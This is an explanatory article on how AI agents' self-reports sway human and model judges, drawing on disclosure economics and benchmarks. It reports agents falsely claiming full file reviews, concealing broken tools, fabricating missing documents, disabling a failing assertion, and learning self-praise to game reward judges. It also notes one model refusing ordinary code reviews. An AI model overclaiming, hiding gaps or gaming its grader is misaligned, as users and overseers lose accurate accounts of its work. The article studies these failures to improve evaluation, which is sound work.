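# Self-advocacy by evaluated AI systems and the vulnerability of judges

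## What judges see and how an AI system can speak for itself

Developers, customers and researchers often grade artificial intelligence (AI) systems by having a person or another AI model read a piece of work and decide how good it is. Often the system that did the work has also written about it, such as in a closing summary or an answer to an objection. Self-advocacy is anything a system says, selects or frames about its own performance that could raise its score without improving the work. How far self-advocacy can change a verdict is partly an old question, since athletes perform before judges and authors submit papers to referees. In all these settings, the candidate is whoever is being judged, whether an AI system, an athlete or an author, and the judge is the person or model that gives the verdict or score.

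### Who does the grading

The simplest judge is a program that compares an answer with a stored one, runs a test suite or looks up a record in a database. In SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, a candidate's patch passes if the project's tests pass. Anthropic's guide for engineers, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, describes such checks as fast, cheap and reproducible, but brittle when a valid answer takes an unexpected form. Another advantage of a test suite is that a system's claims about its own work don't affect the result.

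Automatic checks need a target that somebody can write down in advance, and much useful work has none. Whether a research report is comprehensive depends on what it is for. A market scan and a due diligence report answer to different standards, and experts may disagree about either. That leaves human raters, whose judgment is the usual reference standard. They are slow and expensive, and they do not always agree. When two experts assessed the same 84 runs of web-browsing agents, they reached the same verdict on 89.3%, according to Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*. (An agent is a model that works through many steps with tools such as a browser or a command line.)

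A model judge is a language model that does the rater's job. It receives the work and some instructions, often a rubric listing the criteria, and returns a score, a preference or a critique. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) writes this as ŷ = J(x, C), where x is the work being evaluated, C the supplied context and ŷ the verdict. If a fact is in neither x nor C, and the model does not already know it, the verdict cannot depend on it. Anthropic gives the example of a booking agent that ends its run by announcing that it has booked the flight, when success depends on whether the reservation exists in the airline's database.

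An agentic judge is a model judge with tools, so it can run code, query databases or inspect files before deciding. How much the tools help depends on how well the judge uses them. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes an agentic judge that evaluated freelance projects by opening each deliverable in the appropriate application, as a client would. On the earlier models used to calibrate it, the judge matched the human acceptance rate of about 3%. On two newer models, it accepted 17.9% and 18.8% of projects, while human evaluators accepted 6.25% and 8.33%, though it still ranked the models in nearly the right order. One of the newer models had submitted an attractive bathroom rendering made with an image generator, but the actual 3D model was a malformed lump, which a judge would discover only by opening the file and examining the geometry.

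### What reaches the judge

Suppose an agent receives ten files with instructions to review them all and report any problems. It opens seven, finds some defects and writes a report. A judge's assessment of the agent depends a good deal on what the judge sees.

The bare output is a list of defects, which doesn't show whether the agent read seven files or ten. The trajectory, the full record of the run, would show this because it contains every command the agent issued and what came back. The final report adds the agent's own account of its coverage. The judge may also see an identity label (such as the model's name), notes from anyone who looked at the run earlier, and the agent's reply if a reviewer asks about the three unread files.

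Evaluators differ widely in which of these materials they show the judge. Li's judges of software patches saw the project's name, the issue and the patch, but in the main experiment they did not see the agent's name or closing message. In *Gaming the Judge* (2026), a study of web agents, the judges received whole trajectories, including screenshots and reasoning text. The judge may also see material that the candidate does not control. In *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), Brown, Pahwa and colleagues observe that in everyday use an agentic judge's prompt usually contains earlier assessments of the case, such as a human reviewer's note or a label from a cheaper first screening. In their experiments, a single false note of this kind overturned up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts.

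Screenshots and command outputs come from the environment. The candidate chooses its actions, but it cannot easily make a click on one date look like a click on another. Its reasoning text, final report and replies are testimony, because it can write whatever it likes in them. A trajectory contains both kinds of material, so a judge who reads it also reads the candidate's commentary on its own actions.

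The running example has a real counterpart. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave agents collections of files to review and checked from the tool records which files the agents had touched. They used a lenient standard, counting a file as touched if a single line unique to it had appeared in the agent's context. They then sorted the reports on incomplete reviews into admissions, which disclosed the gap, omissions, which didn't mention it, and explicit overclaims, in which the agent claimed to have read everything. About four in five incomplete reviews led to omissions or explicit overclaims.

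### Four forms of self-advocacy

A candidate can use selective disclosure, showing only part of the evidence it holds. Our agent might describe the defects in the seven files at length and never mention the other three. Every statement would be true, so the judge could not catch the omission by checking the statements one at a time.

It can also assert success, as in "I reviewed all ten files." This is overclaiming when the candidate's own record contradicts the statement. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) uses the term "false success" for a related case, in which an agent says it has finished but the state of the system shows otherwise. A confident tone also counts as asserting success, even when it adds no claim, because it invites the judge to infer competence that the work may not support.

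An AI system can make excuses for its failures. It might say that the three files "contained only boilerplate", that the file system was slow, or that the task was really about the main modules. *Gaming the Judge* treats blaming the environment and quietly redefining the task as separate strategies, and both occur outside the laboratory. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an essay based on long use of coding agents, reports that agents confronted with unfinished work call it future work or a documented limitation, or cite time constraints that do not exist. AI reviewers often accept such excuses.

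The remaining form appeals to reputation or consequences rather than the work itself. The agent might mention that its developer's models lead the rankings, or that a rejection will delay a launch. *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (2026), an experiment on audit judgment, includes an example. A chief financial officer who disagrees with a language model's estimate remarks in passing that the company will soon be recruiting and has been impressed by the model's work, neither of which is relevant to the estimate.

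These descriptions don't require an intention to deceive. Smyth and colleagues define overclaiming by comparing the report with the record, without inferring a motive. The Redwood Research essay's guess is that heuristics learned in training drive the overselling more than deliberate sabotage does. That guess may be wrong, but a judge who believes that the agent read ten files makes the same mistake whatever the agent's motive.

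Forbidding candidates to explain themselves would be a poor remedy. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 "failed" a flight-booking test by finding a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected solution. A judge would need an explanation to see this, and You et al. warn that judges confined to the supplied material may penalise valid approaches because they are unfamiliar. An honest explanation points to something in the work that the judge can check, even though it may well lower the score. The most useful sentence our agent could write, for example, is "I did not open these three files". Honest explanation is hard to separate from self-promotion, because the same summary can direct a judge to the right evidence and flatter its author. We therefore have to ask whether the judge's final verdict is correct, as well as whether the summary changed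 it.

Self-advocacy differs from two related problems, hidden instructions and gaming or tampering with the grader. A hidden instruction is an instruction to the judging model to award full marks, buried in a deliverable. It is meant to take over the judge, not to persuade it as self-advocacy does. CAISI, the AI testing centre at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, found examples of gaming and tampering. One model was supposed to fix a failing assertion in some code but disabled the assertion instead. Another was supposed to bring down a server by exploiting a particular vulnerability but flooded it with random data, and the scoring system counted the crash. Gaming and tampering call for a better test or a sealed environment, which would be needed even if the candidate wrote nothing about itself.

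### Holding the work fixed

*Gaming the Judge* first measures self-advocacy by comparing a boastful agent with a modest one. Two web agents built on the same model attempted 50 tasks. One was told to report its difficulties faithfully, the other to sound confident and treat problems as minor. Their true success rates were nearly identical, yet two model judges credited the confident agent with 19.6 and 22.9 percentage points more success than it had achieved. This suggests that confident presentation sways judges, but an instruction about how to reason can also change what an agent does, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of presentation.

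The cleaner design starts from a finished run. The run's trajectory is a sequence of triples (oᵢ, cᵢ, aᵢ), where oᵢ is what the agent observed at step i, cᵢ is its reasoning text and aᵢ is its action. *Gaming the Judge* rewrote each cᵢ and left every oᵢ and aᵢ unchanged. In one run, the task called for a check-in date of March 30, but the agent clicked March 31. In the original reasoning, the agent noted only that it needed to select March 30. In the rewritten version, it claimed that it had selected that date and that the system had confirmed it. The judge's verdict changed from failure to success, although the wrong click was still in the record. The equivalent test for our file reviewer is to keep the seven file reads and the list of defects, and submit them with three different covering reports, one that admits the gap, one that omits it and one that denies it.

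Such experiments mainly use two measures. The false positive rate is the share of failed attempts that the judge passes as successes. A verdict flip is a change from the verdict the same judge gave without the cue or pressure. It is harmful if it moves away from ground truth, the correct verdict established independently of the judge, and helpful if it moves towards it. Flips in opposite directions partly cancel out in the false positive rate. For example, a judge might wrongly pass 20 of 100 failed attempts. Given more flattering reports, it might then pass 16 of the 80 it had rejected and fail 6 of the 20 it had passed. The false positive rate would rise from 20% to 30%, a net change of ten cases, although 22 verdicts had flipped. *Gaming the Judge* would give a flip rate of 16 in 80, or 20%, because it counts only correct rejections that become passes. Brown and colleagues also count good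 work that a cue causes the judge to fail, so flip rates from different studies are not always comparable.

If a report makes the judge accept more successful attempts as well as more failed ones, the judge has become more lenient but not worse at telling them apart. Li therefore tracks the difference between the share of successes accepted and the share of failures accepted.

Keeping the work fixed is not quite enough, because model judges are inconsistent. When Li gave the same three judges the same patches a second time, with nothing added, 8% to 12% of the verdicts changed. Brown and colleagues therefore judge every case three times with the cue and three times without, and compare the majority verdicts. Any extra text might also have had the same effect, so Li compared three versions of each case: the patch alone, the patch with the agent's own closing message, and the patch with a message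 the same agent had written about a different issue. For the same purpose, the audit experiment used a meaningless sentence of matched length. It also used a neutral request to confirm or revise, which shows how far an estimate drifts when someone merely asks again. Its basic challenge stated a disagreement without arguing for it, because an argument might contain information that should change the answer.

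A high false positive rate does not by itself show that an agent has persuaded the judge. Li's three judges saw only the patch and still accepted a median of 40% to 66% of each agent's failed patches. Some of the "failed" labels may also be wrong. A separate model, shown the maintainers' solution, disputed the test result for 41 of 175 failed patches that most of the judges had accepted. The fixed-work comparison is less sensitive to such errors than a raw score because both versions of a case have the same label, but a wrong label still makes a helpful flip count as harmful.

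### Where the scores go

Public rankings already depend on model judges. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* includes an evaluation of 220 office tasks in which a panel of judges compares deliverables in pairs, and the results become chess-style ratings. Developers also use judges to decide whether a new version is good enough to ship. Li had three judges compare 20 pairs of successive coding agents, and in eight of the 60 comparisons the judge reported an improvement that the software tests could not establish. In a customer-service benchmark, one judge rated the weaker of two agents 17.8 points better, though it was 9 points worse by the database record. This reversal happened because the judge applied a procedural rule that the benchmark ignored, not because of self-advocacy, but a developer who relied on the verdict would still have shipped the wrong agent.

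A judge's bias matters more in training, where the judge's score is the reward and whatever earns reward becomes more common. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately built a judge that added a bonus of 0.5 whenever an answer openly praised itself. A small model trained with this judge learned to praise its own answers. Its score on a benchmark of health questions was 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training with an ordinary judge, and 36.1 after training with the biased one. Because the bias was planted, the experiment shows what such a bias can do but not how common it is. *OPD Before RL* (2026) reports similar behaviour without a planted bias. As training went on, a model increasingly claimed that its answers met the rubric even when the requested derivation or explanation was missing,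 and the judge could still award high scores. By a late stage, a keyword search for such claims flagged 3,082 of 4,096 responses, though some of the claims may have been accurate. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that stronger judges substantially reduced this sort of exploitation but did not eliminate it.

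## What a judge can infer from evidence the candidate selected

If the file-reviewing agent never mentions three of its ten files, the judge may learn something from the omission by asking why a candidate with good news about those files would withhold it. Economists have studied this kind of inference since about 1980, mostly with salesmen and company managers as the candidates. They found that a judge can completely undo the effect of selective disclosure under certain demanding conditions. Much of the later work is about what happens when one of those conditions fails.

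### Why silence can count as bad news

*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) models a salesman who holds N pieces of data about a product. He can report each piece exactly, report it vaguely, or conceal it, but he cannot misreport it, perhaps because the buyer can test the product or because the law punishes false advertising. Formally, a report is a set of possible values for the data, and the set must contain the true values. A salesman whose product scores 0.8 may say "at least 0.3" but not "at least 0.9". He earns a commission, so he always wants the buyer to think as well of the product as possible.

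Suppose that a candidate's quality is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, that the candidate has proof of it, that the judge knows this proof exists, and that the score is the judge's best estimate of quality. If every candidate kept quiet, the judge would give each of them 0.5, so candidates above 0.5 would gain by showing their proof. The silent candidates would then lie between 0 and 0.5 and average 0.25, so everyone above 0.25 would gain by showing their proof too. This process, which economists call unravelling, lowers the cut-off to 0.125 next and continues until only the very worst candidate has nothing to gain.

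Milgrom's own proof doesn't use the rounds. A salesman can always hand over everything, so the report he chooses must leave the buyer with an estimate at least as high as the full data would. But a buyer who understands the salesman's strategy is right on average, so the estimates after selective reports have the same mean as the estimates after full data. Since the estimate after a selective report is never the lower of the two, they must be equal. The salesman therefore conceals nothing that matters to the buyer. (Milgrom credits Sanford Grossman with essentially the same argument.) The buyer's extreme scepticism drives the salesman to full disclosure, because the buyer assumes that anything withheld is as bad as the report allows.

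A judge with this attitude would correctly assume, without opening any tool records, that our agent had not read the three files. This inference is easier because the instructions named ten files, so the judge knows how many to expect. Milgrom admits that his model assumes the buyer can verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know". He suggests, but does not explore, that N could instead be a random number the buyer cannot check.

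### When the candidate may have nothing to show

*Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) addresses a closely related problem. Managers often withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would move the share price without changing the firm's future earnings. If unravelling worked, they would publish it. Dye argues that they can withhold it because the market cannot tell a manager who is hiding a bad forecast from one who has no forecast and cannot prove it.

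Keep quality uniform between 0 and 1, and let p be the probability that the candidate holds proof. Candidates with proof show it if their quality is above some threshold t and hide it otherwise. A share 1 − p of all candidates is then silent for want of proof, with an average quality of 1/2, and a share pt is silent by choice, with an average quality of t/2. The judge's best estimate for a silent candidate is the weighted average:

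[(1 − p)/2 + pt²/2] / [(1 − p) + pt]

A candidate exactly at the threshold gains nothing either way, since proof earns t and silence earns this estimate. Setting the two equal and rearranging gives

pt²/2 + (1 − p)t − (1 − p)/2 = 0,

and the positive solution is t = √(1 − p) / (1 + √(1 − p)). The table works this out for three values of p. Its last column concerns a naive judge, who gives every silent candidate the average score of 0.5, so that candidates hide any proof of a quality below 0.5.

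| Probability p of holding proof | Disclosure threshold t | Candidates who stay silent | Share of the silent who are hiding proof | Naive judge's overestimate of the silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 71% | 29% | 0.08 |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 32% | 68% | 0.20 |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 10% | 90% | 0.25 |

As p approaches 1, the threshold falls towards zero and unravelling returns. The naive judge does worse as p rises, because when proof is more common, a larger share of the silent candidates are withholding it.

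Scepticism also penalises candidates who really have no proof. At p = 0.9, they are worth 0.5 on average but receive 0.24, because the judge can't distinguish them from the 68% of silent candidates who are hiding proof. A judge should therefore be harsher when evidence is more likely to exist. An agent that had a working test suite but reports no test results looks much like the candidate at p = 0.9. An agent that has written a market forecast may have no comparable evidence to show.

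### How people read silence in the laboratory

Unravelling occurs only if judges assume that withheld information is unfavourable and candidates expect them to. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested both conditions in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, using a simple game in which a sender decides whether to reveal private information and a receiver then acts. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about what they had not seen, at least without repeated feedback.

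The researchers also asked the players what they expected of one another. Senders who thought receivers were more credulous withheld more, and these beliefs were accurate on average. So senders withheld bad news because it worked, not because they misunderstood the game. This puts the outcome closer to the naive column of the table than to Milgrom's equilibrium.

Feedback matters for evaluation because a receiver who learns the truth after every round can discover that silence usually meant bad news. Someone who grades a report and never finds out what it omitted can't learn this. The experiment tested people in a simplified game, so it doesn't settle how a model judge would respond, but it does show that intelligent judges can fail to draw the sceptical inference even when it is correct.

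### Reporting the best of several attempts

A candidate can also select evidence by trying repeatedly and reporting the best try. If each attempt's score is the candidate's true quality plus normally distributed noise, the best of n independent attempts exceeds true quality by an average of about 1.16 standard deviations of the noise when n = 5, 1.87 when n = 20 and 2.25 when n = 50. On a benchmark where the standard deviation from run to run is three points, a developer who runs one unchanged system twenty times and publishes the best result gains about 5.6 points on average, and a naive judge attributes the whole gain to quality. Most of the gain comes from the first few attempts, and going from 20 attempts to 50 adds only about another point.

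A judge who knows n can subtract the expected inflation. Milgrom considers a similar case where the buyer has time to examine only k of the N observations. In equilibrium, the salesman shows the k most favourable, and the buyer assumes that every missing observation is no better than the worst one shown. The buyer is not fooled, but does need to know N.

If the noise is normal, a selected score is a better guide than a score picked at random, once the judge has subtracted the predictable inflation. The best of twenty draws has a standard deviation of about 0.53, compared with 1 for a single draw, because the maxima of large samples lie close together. If the noise has a long upper tail, the selected score can be a worse guide. With exponential noise, the best of twenty has a standard deviation of about 1.26, compared with 1 for a single draw, because rare, very high values have a large effect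 on the maximum.

*Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) gives a general condition based on the reverse hazard rate, which is the density of a score divided by the probability of scoring no higher. Selection always benefits the decision maker if this rate is log-supermodular in score and quality (roughly, if the rate at high quality, relative to the rate at low quality, rises with the score), and always harms the decision maker if it is log-submodular. A University of Copenhagen summary gives the example of an oral examination in which the examiner can either ask questions at random or let the candidate pick favourites from a larger batch. Letting the candidate pick can reveal more, provided the examiner knows that it happened and how large the batch was.

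### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

On Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, users put a prompt to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. A statistical procedure, the Bradley–Terry model, turns the wins and losses into ratings. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined two million of these contests, covering 243 models. They found that developers could enter several unreleased variants under false names, look at the results and publish only the one they preferred. The researchers counted 27 variants from Meta on the main board between January and March 2025, just before the release of its Llama 4 models, and ten from Google. Meta had another 16 on the board for vision models. The researchers found no private variants from academic laboratories.

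Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the board, and they used this position to enter two identical copies of a Cohere model as a test. The copies received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model received 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. The researchers also used a simulation to estimate how much a developer would gain from many variants, though the paper's text gives the gain as about 100 points for ten variants in one place and about 50 for twenty in another.

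LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, disputed most of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could enter as many variants as capacity allowed. It also said that the identical copies' ratings had overlapping error margins, so the difference between them was ordinary noise. That is correct, but noise is also how picking the best of n raises a score. A developer who can publish the higher of two noisy ratings gains places without improving anything. LMArena's stronger objection was that the size of the simulated gain depends on how widely the variants' scores spread, and Singh and colleagues had chosen that spread themselves. LMArena's own simulation, based on Arena data, put the gain at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

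The two sides disagree less than they seem to. A gain of 11 points from 50 tries implies a standard error of about five points. The identical copies had margins of roughly 20 points either way. If these were the usual 95% intervals, the standard error was about ten points, and the best of 27 identical copies would gain around 20. That is much less than 100, but four models fell within a range of 17 points.

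*Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note on LMArena's side, objects that the simulation conflates picking a variant that is truly better with picking one that got lucky. If the variants' true strengths have variance q² and the voting adds noise with variance s², then on average a fraction q²/(q² + s²) of the winner's apparent lead is real, which is half when the two variances are equal. As votes accumulate, s² shrinks and nearly all of the lead is real. The note also considers helping developers find their best model part of a benchmark's job.

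Whether the winning variant is better depends on what the voters reward. If one of 27 variants wins because its answers are chattier or more flattering, its appeal to voters is real and will persist however many new votes are collected, but its work may be no better. A similar case arose in April 2025, when LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). LMArena said it would add the publicly available version as a separate entry.

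Singh and colleagues asked the board to publish every score, including those of private variants, and to set a public limit on private testing, for example three variants at a time. The board has done neither. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), the policy as of 30 April 2026, allows all developers to test multiple variants before release. The developer receives the results privately and can withdraw an unreleased model during testing. If the developer later releases the model, Arena marks its score as preliminary until it has enough new votes. The new votes correct for luck in the winner's score, but a reader still cannot see how many variants lost.

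Nobody can make the subtraction without knowing n. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) therefore ask how many hidden variants could have been tested without undermining a published lead. The answer depends on how similar the variants are, because variants that fail on the same questions give their developer fewer independent chances of a lucky score. In their illustrative scenarios, 27 related variants raise the required lead as much as 5 to 19 independent ones would.

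They applied the method to the Open LLM Leaderboard, which marks answers automatically, and looked at 394 cases in which a model from one provider ranked just above a model from another. In 391 of them, the lead was too small to be statistically convincing even assuming no private testing. The top-ranked model had a larger lead, which would remain convincing if its provider had privately tested 13 to 17 variants, depending on how similar the variants were assumed to be. For the lead to remain convincing with 27 variants, they would have to be more alike than at any level of similarity tried. Chance could therefore explain most differences in rank on a crowded leaderboard even without selection, so selection matters mainly for the few leads that seem statistically convincing.

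### A judge who can check only one claim

So far the judge could verify anything the candidate chose to show. A reviewer with one afternoon to check a long deliverable can verify only part of it. *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2004) works out what such a judge should do. In one of its examples, a job applicant describes their performance in two previous jobs, and the hiring employer has time to interview only one of the former employers. The applicant may lie, but the interview reveals the truth about that one job.

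Suppose the two performances are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and the employer wants to hire only if they add up to at least 1. The best an employer can do without the applicant's input is to check the first job and hire if performance there was at least 1/2, which is a mistake a quarter of the time. Now suppose the applicant chooses which job the employer checks. If the bar stays at 1/2, the error rate is still a quarter. The employer no longer rejects anyone deserving, but wrongly hires a quarter of all applicants, because anyone with one decent job will point to it. Raising the bar to 2/3 reduces the error rate to 1/6. A judge can therefore benefit from evidence the candidate selected, as long as the judge sets a higher bar for it than for evidence picked at random.

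No rule can do better than 1/6 here, and the reason comes from comparing three applicants. One deserves the job. The other two do not, but one of them matches the deserving applicant's performance in the first job and the other matches it in the second. The employer either wrongly rejects the deserving applicant's case or accepts it after checking at most one job. If the employer accepts it, at least one of the undeserving applicants could have made the same case and passed the same check. So for any rule, the probabilities of error on the three applicants add up to at least one. Glazer and Rubinstein call this the L-principle, after the shape the three make on a grid.

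Sometimes the judge does better by choosing at random what to check. Suppose a defence lawyer claims that two witnesses contradict each other, and the judge can investigate only one. Neither testimony alone can show a contradiction, so the judge cannot simply ask for one strong piece of evidence. The judge can, however, have the lawyer state what both witnesses will say, then toss a coin to decide which one to investigate. A lawyer whose witnesses agree has to misdescribe at least one, and the judge catches the lie half the time. If each testimony can take three equally likely values, the judge errs in one case in six under this rule, compared with two in nine under the best rule without a coin.

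Random checking is sometimes no better than ignoring the applicant. In the hiring example, both err a quarter of the time. If a share δ of candidates deserves acceptance, rejecting everyone errs with probability δ, and checking one of the two claims at random errs with probability at most (1 − δ)/2. The smaller of these never exceeds 1/3, so a judge who can check one of two claims can always keep the probability of error to at most 1/3 by choosing the better of these rules. Glazer and Rubinstein also show that the best rule is credible, meaning that a judge who has heard the candidate's case has no reason to depart from the rule.

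### When the candidate can invent claims

The unravelling argument assumes that a report must contain the truth, but an agent's closing message is under no such rule. An agent that read seven files can write "I reviewed all ten files" as easily as one that read ten. If judges reward the sentence, both kinds of agent have reason to write it, and a judge can't use it to distinguish them. In Dye's model, dropping this rule also removes the threshold, since a candidate of quality 0.1 can now claim 0.95.

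Scepticism about silence can make matters worse when nobody checks the claims. If a judge marks down an agent that omits the three files but believes one that falsely says it read them, a developer who trains agents against that judge would be teaching them to lie instead of omit. The lesson of unravelling is that a judge should assume the worst about missing information, but this is safe only if the judge can also verify the claims an agent does make.

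Corrections for picking the best of n attempts have the same weakness. A judge can subtract 1.87 standard deviations from the best score of twenty, but a developer who ran a hundred attempts can claim to have run only twenty. Yang and Chen note that a declared count does not by itself establish how a developer arrived at its candidates.

Glazer and Rubinstein's rules hold up better because they already assume that a candidate can say anything. They still need a claim specific enough for one check to refute, and a check whose result the candidate cannot write. If a file-reviewing agent says "I reviewed all ten files", the judge can pick a file and see whether the agent opened it, using a tool record that the agent cannot write. "I carried out a thorough review" gives the judge nothing to look up. When no check is possible, how much weight such a claim deserves depends on how often the agents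 that make it have done the work.

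## How accurately AI agents report their own work

OverclaimBench, a file-review experiment published by Smyth and colleagues in September 2026, shows how often AI agents falsely claim to have reviewed every file. In 409 of 1,140 runs, the agent claimed a complete review that its own tool records contradicted. In another 366, it had accessed every file. Even if it claimed a complete review in all 366, slightly more than half of such claims were false.

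### Counting the files an agent opened

OverclaimBench has five scenarios, each a plausible office request. The agent must audit the security of a billing service (100 files), review an infrastructure configuration (100 files), decide whether a payments service is ready for release (221 files), check a collection of mathematical proofs (240 files) or turn a software team's backlog into a plan (519 documents). All the tools worked. The prompts put no pressure on the agent and asked it to say how it had scoped its review.

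Twelve models attempted each scenario 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code reviews on security grounds. A file counted as touched if the model or a subagent (a second agent that does part of the work) read even one line of it. A model judge then received the report and the list of untouched files, and decided whether the report disclosed that those files were unread, omitted this or denied it. When the judge repeated each decision eight times, all eight agreed for 91% of the incomplete reviews.

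Agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of runs. An agent may reasonably search a repository instead of reading all of it, but agents disclosed that they had skipped files in only 19.6% of the incomplete reviews. They left this out in 27.5% and explicitly claimed a full review in 52.8%, so 80.4% of the incomplete reviews were misleading.

| Model | Incomplete reviews | Admitted the gap | Omitted it | Falsely claimed a full review | Misleading share |
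|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 | 25 | 0 | 36 | 59% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60 | 21 | 8 | 31 | 65% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 60 | 20 | 5 | 35 | 67% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 | 13 | 1 | 39 | 75% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 | 20 | 54 | 8 | 76% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57 | 10 | 5 | 42 | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75 | 13 | 14 | 48 | 83% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 6 | 12 | 22 | 85% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67 | 10 | 15 | 42 | 85% |
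| GPT-5.6-terra | 82 | 8 | 46 | 28 | 90% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59 | 3 | 22 | 34 | 95% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78 | 3 | 31 | 44 | 96% |

The models misled in different ways. Claude Opus 5 never left a gap unmentioned, so all of its misleading reports were false claims. Grok-4.6 made only eight false claims, the fewest of any model, but in 54 reviews it did not mention the gap. An evaluator who checked only explicit statements would rank Grok-4.6 as the most honest of the twelve models, although it misled about as often as Claude Fable 5.

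Some of the false claims were extreme. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 reported that it had read all 240 proofs in full, but it had opened only one. Reports could also omit important facts even when every sentence was accurate. GPT-5.6-terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of the payments service, but left out that it had never opened 85 of them. Claude Opus 5 gave an equally specific but honest report, listing which proofs it had read line by line and calling the unread ones "the main gap in what I'm telling you".

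The lenient test probably understates the problem. In 17.8% of the runs that touched every file, the agent read less than half of the lines, and the benchmark would not count it as false if the agent claimed to have read those files in full.

Each scenario also contained one to four planted defects, such as a fraud alarm whose response someone had switched off. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of the defects, about 1.8 times the 32.4% missed by agents that had touched every file. The miss rate was 42.0% for omissions and 76.8% for admissions. Admissions had the highest rate partly because they were common in the proof review, where the defects were hard to find. Differences in scenario difficulty also affect the 1.8 ratio, so it does not isolate the effect of a false claim. Much of the difference probably comes from unread files, since agents reported 83.2% of the defects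 whose evidence they had read in full and only 1.8% of the rest. An agent that admits its review is incomplete warns the user that defects may remain, a warning the user loses when the agent falsely claims completeness.

Requiring agents to use subagents helped them complete more reviews but did not make them more honest about incomplete ones. In 1,200 further runs on six models, half with delegation, the number of incomplete reviews fell from 342 without delegation to 195 with it. Agents gave misleading reports on 93.8% of the incomplete reviews with delegation, compared with 80.7% without. Misleading reports still fell from 46% to 30.5% of all runs because fewer reviews were incomplete. An agent that delegates may not know what its subagents skipped, but it could ask them.

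These rates apply to long and tedious reviews. The researchers developed the scenarios mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, and simpler collections of files did not reliably produce the behaviour. The results therefore do not measure how often agents overclaim across all their work.

### When something blocks the task

In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied what agents report when they cannot finish a task, whereas the agents in OverclaimBench could have finished theirs. They gave 11 models 200 tasks with problems that an honest agent would report, such as a broken file-reading tool, a file that did not contain the answer, or a requested document that did not exist.

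When the reading tool was broken, the models answered without mentioning the failure in an average of 62.5% of tasks. When the file lacked the necessary information, the figure was 76.4%. In another version, the researchers placed a readable decoy with a similar name next to an unreadable file, and the models used the decoy without saying so in 53.6% of tasks. When asked to download a document that did not exist, they made one up and saved it in 45% of tasks. The study did not count a made-up file against the agent if the agent or the file gave any hint that the contents were synthetic.

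GPT-5 never concealed that a document was missing from the web, but it concealed a broken reading tool in 62.5% of tasks.

Some of the concealment comes from how people phrase requests. Many tasks demanded an answer in a fixed format, such as one option from a list, which leaves little room to report a failure. When the researchers dropped this demand for three models, concealment fell by 22.5 to 40 percentage points. Explicitly telling the models to report problems and not to guess also reduced concealment, but the three models still hid the obstacle in 25% to 50% of tasks. All 11 models are at least a year old, so the exact rates are out of date.

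### Reports from real coding sessions

Tasks built to expose a problem can exaggerate how common it is. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) instead used SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents. They sampled 435 work reports and compared each with the record that preceded it. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 reports (37%), and three or more in 57. The true share may be higher, because they left a claim unresolved when they could not check it against the record. The developers had chosen to publish their logs, so they may not be typical.

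In a larger study of 20,574 coding sessions, cited by Smyth and colleagues, Tang and colleagues found that inaccurate self-reports made up 22.6% of the episodes in which an agent departed from what its developer wanted. The denominator, which differs from the smaller study's, is the number of these episodes rather than all sessions.

To learn what the false claims look like, Yang and colleagues analysed 339 that a user had challenged and the agent had then withdrawn or corrected. They sorted these into four categories, which overlap slightly:

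- Overstated success (69%), in which the agent declares work complete or working beyond what the record establishes.
- Misreported observations (13%), such as a wrong count or a test result that the agent misdescribes.
- Faulty technical explanations (12%), in which the agent presents a guess about a cause as a finding, or states an incorrect rule.
- Misattributed evidence (8%), in which the agent credits real work or results to the wrong source, component or version.

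Most of these reports describe some real work. In one case, an agent merged a set of changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done", but it had pushed to the wrong repository. In another, an agent started a plugin in a test that used a stand-in for the real program, then told the user that the plugin should "start normally". The plugin hung the next time the user tried it. The tests did pass in both cases, but they didn't establish what the agent claimed. Users needed an average of 4.3 more messages to sort out a disputed claim.

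Only 3.8% of the claims misstated whether or when the agent had taken an action, or what that action had changed. This seems to conflict with OverclaimBench, where agents often claimed to have read files they had not opened. Part of the explanation may be that the 3.8% figure comes from a sample of claims that users had challenged. Users notice when a plugin hangs, but an unread file produces no error message, so such a sample will contain few false claims about reading files.

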